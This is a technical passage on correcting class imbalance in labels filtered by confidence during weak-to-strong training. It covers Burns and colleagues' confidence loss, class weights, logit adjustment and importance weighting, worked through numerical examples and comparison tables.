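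Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, the correction raised accuracy on classifying news topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. With one example, it raised accuracy on classifying question types from 57.7% to 75.7%. On a two-way entailment task, it made no difference without examples and lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 65.5% with eight. For news topics, the correction came close to the best one of its kind found by a search using true labels.

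An empty input can itself bias a model toward one label. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan et al., 2023) reports this on a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, and the model tends to say that the sentence contains the answer. Dividing out this bias lowered the smaller PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%.

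Their alternative estimates the preference from real items. It averages each class's log-probability over a batch of unlabelled items, then subtracts that average from each item's log-probability for the class. This gave 82.5% accuracy on the same task. The next table gives average accuracies over 13 language tasks, with one example per class in the prompt.

| Model | No correction | Empty input | Batch Calibration |
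|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |

About ten unlabelled items were enough to get a strong result. But Batch Calibration in effect aligns labels to equal shares, so it corrects any surplus of one class in the batch as if it were bias. It lowered the larger model's accuracy on two paraphrase tasks, from 73.2% to 70.4% and from 82.6% to 79.6%. An unequal true class mix would explain these losses, though Zhou and colleagues don't test this. A variant that uses labelled data to decide how much of the average to subtract raised the smaller model's overall accuracy by another point.

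Bhatt and Ivanova's correction, described earlier, avoids this problem because it takes its averages from questions balanced by class, but it needs true labels.

All of these methods change the supervisor's labels before any filtering, and their developers measured the accuracy of the labels, not of a student trained on them. A constant preference probably explains only part of the skew in the running example, so these methods would fix only part of it.

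### The auxiliary confidence loss

A developer can also build a target class mix into the student's training. Burns and colleagues did this in the method that worked best on their language tasks, which encourages the student to trust its own predictions when it disagrees with the weak labels. The loss for one item is

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂_t)

CE is the cross-entropy, f is the student's probability of yes, and f_w is the weak label. f̂_t is the student's prediction turned into a hard label, which is 1 if f is above a cut-off t and 0 otherwise. Over the first 20% of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

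Training with this loss is the same as training on a blend of the two labels, (1 − α)·f_w + α·f̂_t. Suppose the weak label gives yes a probability of 0.30 but the student predicts yes. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which favors the student's answer.

If the cut-off t were fixed at 0.5, a student that leaned toward yes would harden most of its predictions to yes, and training on them would strengthen the lean. Burns and colleagues therefore set t to the median of the student's predictions in each batch, so that exactly half become yes and half no. If a student gives every item in a batch a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the lower half still become no. This aligns the student's labels, rather than the supervisor's, to equal shares of yes and no.

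With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR over the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. The loss also made students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, stopping training at the highest true accuracy, instead of by agreement with the weak labels, would have added about 15 points to the PGR under ordinary training and about 5 with the confidence loss.

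Burns and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the balancing step had little or no effect for most model pairs and data sets but a significant benefit for a few. The simpler confidence losses described earlier, which failed on highly imbalanced data, also gave negative results without the balancing. The paper's data sets were close to balanced, so the median was usually the right cut-off and the student had little skew to amplify. The step may matter more on a skewed training set, but the median would be the wrong cut-off there.

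Burns and colleagues note that an unbalanced data set needs a different cut-off, computed from the weak labels. They implement this in the code that OpenAI released, whose settings don't exactly match the paper's. For each batch, the code does the following.

1. It averages the soft weak labels, which gives the supervisor's estimate of the batch's class mix.
2. It sets the cut-off at the quantile of the student's predictions that matches this mix. If the weak labels average 55% yes, the 55% of items with the highest yes probability become yes.
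3. It blends the hardened predictions with the weak labels. The weight on the student's predictions stays at or below 0.05 for the first 10% of training, then jumps to 0.5.

The median rule and the released code give very different results on a filtered set. In the running example, a batch of 32 retained items has on average about 25 yes labels and 7 no labels, and about 23 of the 32 items are truly yes. The results below are for this batch, with hard weak labels and α = 0.5.

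| Cut-off | Student's predictions hardened to yes | Hardened labels that must be wrong | Yes share of the blended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (paper) | 16 of 32 | at least 7 | 64% |
| Average weak label (code) | 25 of 32 | at least 2 | 79% |

The released code passes the filter's skew on to the student's own targets, so even a student that does not lean toward yes gets targets that are 79% yes from both halves of the loss. Using the median counteracts the skew, but only by labelling at least seven true yes items in each batch as no. Both problems come from applying the loss to a set whose mix of yes and no the filter has changed.

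A developer could avoid this problem by filtering only the weak-label term and computing the student's term on batches from the whole pool, since the student's predictions don't require weak labels. The target for the cut-off would then be the pool's mix, which an audit can estimate. This suggestion is based on the arithmetic, and none of the experiments described here tests it.

The confidence loss may also be less reliable than the original results suggest. The research group EleutherAI repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with three changes to the cross-entropy loss, including this one, and found none convincingly better than the unmodified loss. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that students trained on weak labels filtered by a learned trust score match or surpass students trained on true labels, but a better filter can still keep more of one class than another.

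### Small batches and many classes

Forcing a class mix on each batch causes errors, because a small random batch rarely has exactly the pool's mix. A random batch of 32 from a balanced pool has exactly 16 yes items only 14% of the time. Even if the student ranked every item correctly, the median rule would mislabel an average of 2.2 items per batch, or 7%. The released code partly avoids this, because its cut-off moves with the weak labels in each batch. Berthelot and colleagues average over many batches, which reduces the noise in the estimated mix without forcing each batch to match it.

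Rare classes make this worse. If a class makes up 2% of the pool, 52% of batches of 32 contain no example of it, so a rule that gave the class one place in every batch would be wrong at least that often. Assigning labels jointly over the whole pool avoids this problem, and fixed weak labels make this practical because the developer has to run the assignment only once.

Burns and colleagues say their balancing is feasible only with a small number of classes, and the released code accepts exactly two. The method has no direct equivalent for chess moves or free-form answers. They also tried a loss without batch-level balancing, which makes the target for each class proportional to the product of the supervisor's and the student's probabilities for that class. This loss beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss. They suggest it might extend to tasks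 where the model writes its answers, because each item's target depends on that item alone.

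## Reweighting classes and adjusting the student's outputs

A developer can also leave the filter and its labels unchanged and correct the class imbalance during or after the student's training. These corrections need no extra labels and are easy to add to an existing pipeline, but they can only use the items the filter kept.

### Class weights

A class weight multiplies the loss on every item with a given label. To make the retained set count as if it had the target mix, the developer divides each class's target share by its retained share:

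w_k = π_k / r_k

In the 10,000-item example, with an equal split as the target, the weights are 0.50/0.786 = 0.64 for yes and 0.50/0.214 = 2.33 for no. The 3,300 yes labels then have a total weight of 2,100, as do the 900 no labels.

Weighting evens out the classes but adds no information about the scarce one. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would estimate an average about as precisely:

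(Σw)² / Σw² = 4,200² / 6,236 ≈ 2,830

The weights therefore reduce the effective sample size of the 4,200 labels by about a third. That is still better than cutting the yes labels to 900, which would leave 1,800 labels. With equal targets, the effective sample size cannot exceed four times the number of no labels, here 3,600, however many yes labels the filter keeps.

Weighting also magnifies errors in the scarce class. Each wrong no label now counts 3.67 times as much as a wrong yes label. In the example, the no labels are the more accurate ones, so weighting lowers the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 8.9% to 7.5%. If only 70% of the 900 no labels were right, weighting would raise that share from 14.3% to 20%. In the sky photographs with 1% of the images labelled, the shortfall in mixed cloud implied a weight of about 8, but only a third of the retained mixed-cloud labels were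 right.

In the retained set, 78.6% of the weak labels are yes, but the true answer is yes for 71.8% of the examples. Class weights based on the true shares are 0.70 for yes and 1.77 for no.

| Basis of the weights | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Yes share by label | Yes share by true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1 | 1 | 78.6% | 71.8% |
| Label shares | 0.64 | 2.33 | 50.0% | 47.5% |
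| True shares | 0.70 | 1.77 | 59.0% | 55.2% |
| Solved for an even split of true answers | 0.67 | 2.20 | 52.9% | 50.0% |

Weighting the classes by their true shares leaves a surplus of yes, because the developer can attach weights only to labels. The 330 no items labeled yes therefore get the yes weight.

Whether to use weights from label shares or from the last row depends on what the student does with wrong labels. If it learns to reproduce them, and they are spread evenly within each class, weights from label shares put its boundary exactly where the evidence favours neither answer. A student that recognises the true answers despite the wrong labels needs the weights from the last row. The two sets of weights are close, so label counts are good enough here, and they don't require an audit of the retained set.

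### Logit adjustment

A model's logits are its scores for each class before it converts them to probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, describe two ways to remove a known class mix from them. If f_k is the logit for class k, the developer can train as usual and then choose the class with the highest

f_k − log r_k

Alternatively, the developer can add log r_k to each logit inside the training loss and predict with the plain logits. The added term accounts for the class mix, so the student doesn't have to learn it. Both versions target equal class shares. For other target shares π_k, the developer replaces log r_k with log(r_k/π_k).

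Suppose a student trained on the retained labels gives an item a 75% probability of yes, so its log-odds are log 3 = 1.10. The adjustment subtracts the difference between the log shares of yes and no, log(0.786/0.214) = 1.30, which leaves log-odds of −0.20. The probability of yes falls to 45%, so the answer changes to no. With the true shares, the adjustment is only 0.93 and the probability is 54%, so the answer stays yes.

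A developer who used both versions would subtract 1.30 twice and give the item an 18% probability of yes. Menon and colleagues warn against this, but they prove that a developer can split the correction between class weights and an offset. In the example, weighting the no class 1.91 times as heavily as the yes class and using an offset of 0.65 would apply the full correction once. Correcting twice lowered accuracy in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), which reports 47.2% on photographs of 100 kinds of object with logit adjustment alone and 45.0% with class-balanced sampling added. Adding the sampling raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 5.3 points but lowered it on the most common classes by 13.7.

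Logit adjustment works well on the problem it was designed for, classification with a few common classes and many rare ones. The table gives the balanced error that Menon and colleagues measured on image datasets of this kind.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Adjusted at prediction | Adjusted in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| 100 kinds of object | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
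| ImageNet, long-tailed version | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

The imbalance in the first two collections came from downsampling each class, so the images left in a rare class were typical of it.

Adjusting the student's outputs at prediction also relies on calibrated probabilities. If training has doubled all of a student's log-odds, the skew in them is 2.60, so subtracting 1.30 removes only half of it. Menon and colleagues suggest multiplying the log shares by a scaling factor. The best factor cut the error on the ten-class photographs from 22.6% to 19.1%, though a developer who had to choose the factor in advance might gain less.

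### Why a constant offset can overcorrect

The derivation of logit adjustment assumes label shift, as *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) both explain. A confidence filter violates that assumption.

The filter kept 60.3% of the true yes items and 23.7% of the true no items, which multiplies the overall odds of yes by 60.3/23.7 = 2.54. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a particular item also depend on how common it is within each class. An item that passed the filter is 1/0.603 = 1.66 times as common among yes items in the retained set as in the pool, and 1/0.237 = 4.22 times as common among no items. This multiplies its odds of yes by 1.66/4.22 = 0.39, which exactly cancels the 2.54. The item's true odds are therefore the same in the retained set as in the pool, so there is no shift to subtract.

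A student that learned the right odds for every item would therefore get worse with logit adjustment. Subtracting 1.30 from its log-odds would change its prediction from yes to no on every item with a probability of yes between 50% and 78.6%. Real students learn part of the skew, for the reasons given earlier, so the right offset is between zero and 1.30.

A developer can estimate the offset from the student's average prediction. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) corrects a model using this average instead of the class counts in its training data, which raised the accuracy of ten earlier methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points across two image collections. In the example, if the student's predictions on the whole unfiltered pool averaged 62% yes against a target of 50%, the offset would be log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, and the item at 75% would fall to 65% and stay yes. As with alignment, the correction depends on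 an accurate target.

An offset cannot repair what the student never learned within a class. In the claim-checking task, suppose the student gives a 75% probability of yes both to supported claims it is unsure about and to claims that the passage never mentions. An offset moves both groups together, so one large enough to change the answers for unmentioned claims to no would also change the answers for the supported claims. *LT-Soups* (2025) also describes earlier evidence that retraining all of an image model's parameters with logit adjustment distorts how it represents rare classes, and that changing only a few parameters helps.

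### Weighting by the chance of being kept

Inverse-probability weighting avoids the label-shift assumption by correcting item by item. If an item had a 25% chance of entering the training set, it gets a weight of 4, because it stands for four items like it. As Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, when a sample comes from a distribution p and the target is q, weighting each item by q(x)/p(x) makes the weighted average over the sample equal, in expectation, to the average over the target. This requires every kind of item in the target to have some chance of appearing in the sample.

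With a hard threshold, weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of being retained changes nothing. The 4,200 retained items each had a chance of 1, so they get a weight of 1. The 5,800 discarded items each had a chance of 0, so their weight would be 1/0, and they are no longer in the training set to be weighted. Class weights can make the 900 confident "no" labels count as 2,100, but those 900 are still the easiest "no" items in the pool.

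The developer can give every item a chance of being kept by adding randomness to the filter. If the filter keeps all labels with confidence above 0.9 and a random quarter of the rest, it adds 550 yes labels and 900 no labels. The table compares this filter with some alternatives. The shares and accuracies account for any weights.

| Design | Labels used | Yes share | Label accuracy | Effective sample size |
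|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9 | 4,200 | 78.6% | 91.1% | 4,200 |
| Threshold, with class weights | 4,200 | 50.0% | 92.5% | 2,830 |
| Threshold, plus a quarter of the rest | 5,650 | 68.1% | 86.4% | 5,650 |
| The same, with the quarter weighted by 4 | 5,650 | 55.0% | 80.4% | 3,650 |
| Threshold, plus a third of the discarded no labels | 5,400 | 61.1% | 88.8% | 5,400 |
| All weak labels | 10,000 | 55.0% | 80.4% | 10,000 |

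Full inverse-probability weighting gives the retained examples the same yes share and accuracy as all 10,000 weak labels, but with a much smaller effective sample size. Since the weak labels already exist, the developer might as well train on all of them. Random retention is useful only with smaller weights, as a compromise between clean labels and full coverage.

A milder compromise is to keep extra labels only from the scarce class. Keeping a random third of the discarded "no" labels adds 1,200 labels that are 81% right, while the quota rule described earlier would add the 1,200 most confident ones, about 86% right. The random third is five points less accurate, but it includes doubtful "no" items from the whole range, which may be worth it if the filter has removed one kind of "no" item entirely.

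### Keeping every label and weighting the loss

Weights that rise with confidence can replace a filter. Guo and Yang compared the two methods on 16 combinations of model pair and data set. With all reworded versions included, filtering beat weighting in 10 combinations, lost in 5 and tied in 1. When both methods trained on samples the size of the original data set, filtering won in 9, lost in 5 and tied in 2.

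Results in the same-size comparison depended on the task. On ETHICS, where students copied many of the supervisor's errors, filtering beat weighting by 5 to 10 points in every model pair. On MMLU, weighting was better in all four pairs, by up to 4 points. Guo and Yang argue that filtering makes training more stable because it doesn't change the loss, and that weighting may converge more slowly but loses no information. Neither comparison shows what happened to the balance of the student's answers.

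Rahman and Caragea compute the weights from the students instead of the supervisor. They train two small classifiers on a language model's labels and record the probability each classifier gives to each label during training. The weights computed from one classifier are the average probability plus its standard deviation, and those from the other are the average minus the standard deviation. For a label with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Each classifier trains with the weights computed from the other. Both therefore give high weight to labels that are consistently plausible, but only one gives high weight to ambiguous labels.

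This method had the best average rank of the 14 methods compared on five text collections, and it beat the language model that supplied the labels on four of them. It also used a small set of true labels, which a strong student wouldn't have, to start the classifiers and to fine-tune them at the end. Weights from the student's confidence could still help if the student recognises items that the supervisor was unsure about. If the student has the same doubts, the weights reproduce the skew in a milder form.

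### Whether weights last in large networks

A more basic problem with class weights is that a large network can fit every training label, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift between classes. In small models that can't fit all the data, the weights affect which errors the model makes.

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed the share of test images classified as dogs, but this effect had mostly gone after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). The effect also vanished when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

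The mathematics is simplest for a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate. Let z be an item's margin, meaning how far its score lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large margins, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z). A weight w changes this to

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

so the weight acts like a fixed shift of log w in the margin. In the example, the no weight is 3.67 times the yes weight, a shift of 1.30. Training keeps increasing the margins, because that always lowers the loss. A shift of 1.30 matters when margins are around 3 and hardly at all when they are around 30. In the limit, the boundary is the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest items of each class, whatever the weights.

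The logit adjustment used in training is also a fixed shift, and *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) proves that its effect fades in the same way on separable data. Soft labels don't preserve the effect of class weights either, because a student flexible enough to match every soft label exactly has the lowest possible loss under any weights.

Removing items from the training data has a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks assigned more images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. A student trained on a filtered set is in the same situation, except that the filter removes the doubtful items, which would have been nearest the decision boundary.

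Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) dispute that weighting is useless for large networks in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. They attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the cross-entropy loss and use a loss that falls like 1/z^α for well-classified items, where z is the margin. A weight then multiplies the margin by a constant factor instead of shifting it, so its effect doesn't fade. For two well-separated clusters in very many dimensions, they prove that a classifier trained with the weighted loss can reach an error near zero on balanced test data, while the unweighted limit of cross-entropy has an error of at least 1/8.

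Their result for α = 1 requires a weight near the cube of the class ratio. In the example, that weight is 3.67³, or about 49, instead of 3.67. In their experiments on imbalanced sets of photographs, their method beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 points. However, the theory assumes correct labels, and a weight of 49 on the no class would also apply to its 45 wrong labels.

A simpler remedy is to stop training early or to penalize large parameters, which keeps the margins small. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularization, one such penalty, restored some of the effect of the weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. The size of the correction then depends on the strength of the penalty, and they ask how a developer should choose it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) also reports that early stopping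 and strong penalties preserve the effect of the weights, but adds that the resulting model may not generalize better, since the margins change as well.

Early stopping is already the norm for language models. Developers typically fine-tune BERT, a text model, for three or four passes over the training data. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, and with extreme class weights, the share of its answers in each class took more than 100 passes to settle. Class weights should therefore still affect a strong student after ordinary fine-tuning, though not necessarily in the way the developer wants.

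### Results from fine-tuned language models

Recent experiments suggest that they often don't. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) fine-tuned text models for three passes on 938 sentences from app reviews, with nine possible emotions. The most common emotion appeared in 371 sentences of the full collection and the rarest in 24. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 over the emotions, for a single model that predicts all nine and for a set of separate yes/no models.

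| Correction | One model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0.450 |
| Higher weight on examples of rare emotions | 0.303 | 0.359 |
| Higher weight on all of a rare emotion's loss | 0.185 | 0.345 |
| Focal loss | 0.462 | 0.461 |
| Fewer examples of common emotions (best setting) | 0.394 | 0.414 |
| 200 generated examples per emotion | 0.580 | 0.498 |

Focal loss gives less weight to items that the model already classifies well. Plain class weights made both kinds of model worse. The weights still had an effect after three passes, but it was too strong and poorly targeted. Weighting the rare examples by up to about 44 raised the single model's probabilities so much that it assigned most sentences three emotions, the maximum allowed.

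Adding new examples helped far more than reweighting. The single model had never predicted anger, fear or surprise, but it began to after the researchers added 50 generated sentences per emotion. With 100 per emotion, the same weights on rare examples became useful and produced the best score, 0.591. This suggests that weights work better once a class has enough varied examples. A language model wrote the sentences, and three people checked a sample of them. In weak-to-strong training, nobody could reliably check the generated items, but the items that the confidence filter discarded are a ready source of varied "no" examples.

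*Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) found a similar benefit from changing the data. Language models fine-tuned on its full, imbalanced set chose the most common level, "Low", in more than 90% of test cases. Training them instead on 111 examples of each level raised macro-F1 for every model. The experiment did not include class weights, so it shows that balance mattered but not that cutting data is the best way to achieve it.

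Developers who do use weights now tend to soften them. *Distilled Rapid Embedding Transfer (DRET)* (2026), which labels words in medical text, replaces strict inverse-frequency weights with hand-set ones because strict weights can make training unstable. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) handles a 225-to-1 imbalance with weights of (1 − β)/(1 − β^n), where n is the number of examples in a class and β is 0.9995. Each extra example counts a little less than the one before. For the 3,300 "yes" and 900 "no" labels, this formula would give "no" 2.2 times the weight of "yes", compared with 3.67 times under strict inverse-frequency weights. *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026) bases its weights on both class frequency and the model's confidence on each example.

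*Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses for models that classify cells, averaging the results over nine settings. Logit adjustment found more cells of rare types but had the lowest precision on them. A class-balanced loss improved precision by 0.031 and recall by 0.054. The study concludes that logit adjustment mainly moved the boundary between cell types instead of separating them better. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), a method for classifying Chinese scholarly texts, limits this side effect by adjusting only rare classes, and only when the imbalance is large.

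None of these models trained on confidence-filtered labels, so the experiments don't test the combination of a scarce class, missing low-confidence items and wrong labels that a filtered set has.

### Comparing the corrections

A developer can change which labels pass the filter, change the labels themselves, or change how the student uses them.

| Correction | What the developer needs to know | What it preserves | Where it breaks |
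|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds or quotas for each class | Target mix, and how accurate the labels just below the current threshold are | The supervisor's labels, with equal weight for each | When a class's less confident labels are mostly wrong, or the supervisor rarely uses the class |
| Distribution alignment | Target mix, and the supervisor's average prediction over the pool | Every item in the pool, if no filter follows | When the target is wrong, or when the skew lies among labels too confident for the shift to move |
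| Class weights | Target mix, and the label counts in the retained set | The retained labels and their error rate within each class | When the student trains until it fits everything, or the scarce class has too few or too many wrong labels |
| Logit adjustment at prediction | Target mix, and how far the student leans | The trained student, so the developer can change the target without retraining | When the student leans more on some kinds of item than on others |

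Lowering a class's threshold is the only correction in the table that gives the student hard labels on new items of a scarce class. It should therefore come first when an audit shows that those labels are accurate enough, with weights making up any remaining difference. If only 1,500 "no" labels are accurate enough to keep, against 2,100 "yes" labels, the weights are 0.86 for "yes" and 1.20 for "no", and the effective sample size is 3,500 out of 3,600. Weights this close to 1 barely reduce the effective sample size and magnify few errors. The developer can then measure the trained student's remaining lean on the unfiltered pool and subtract only that.
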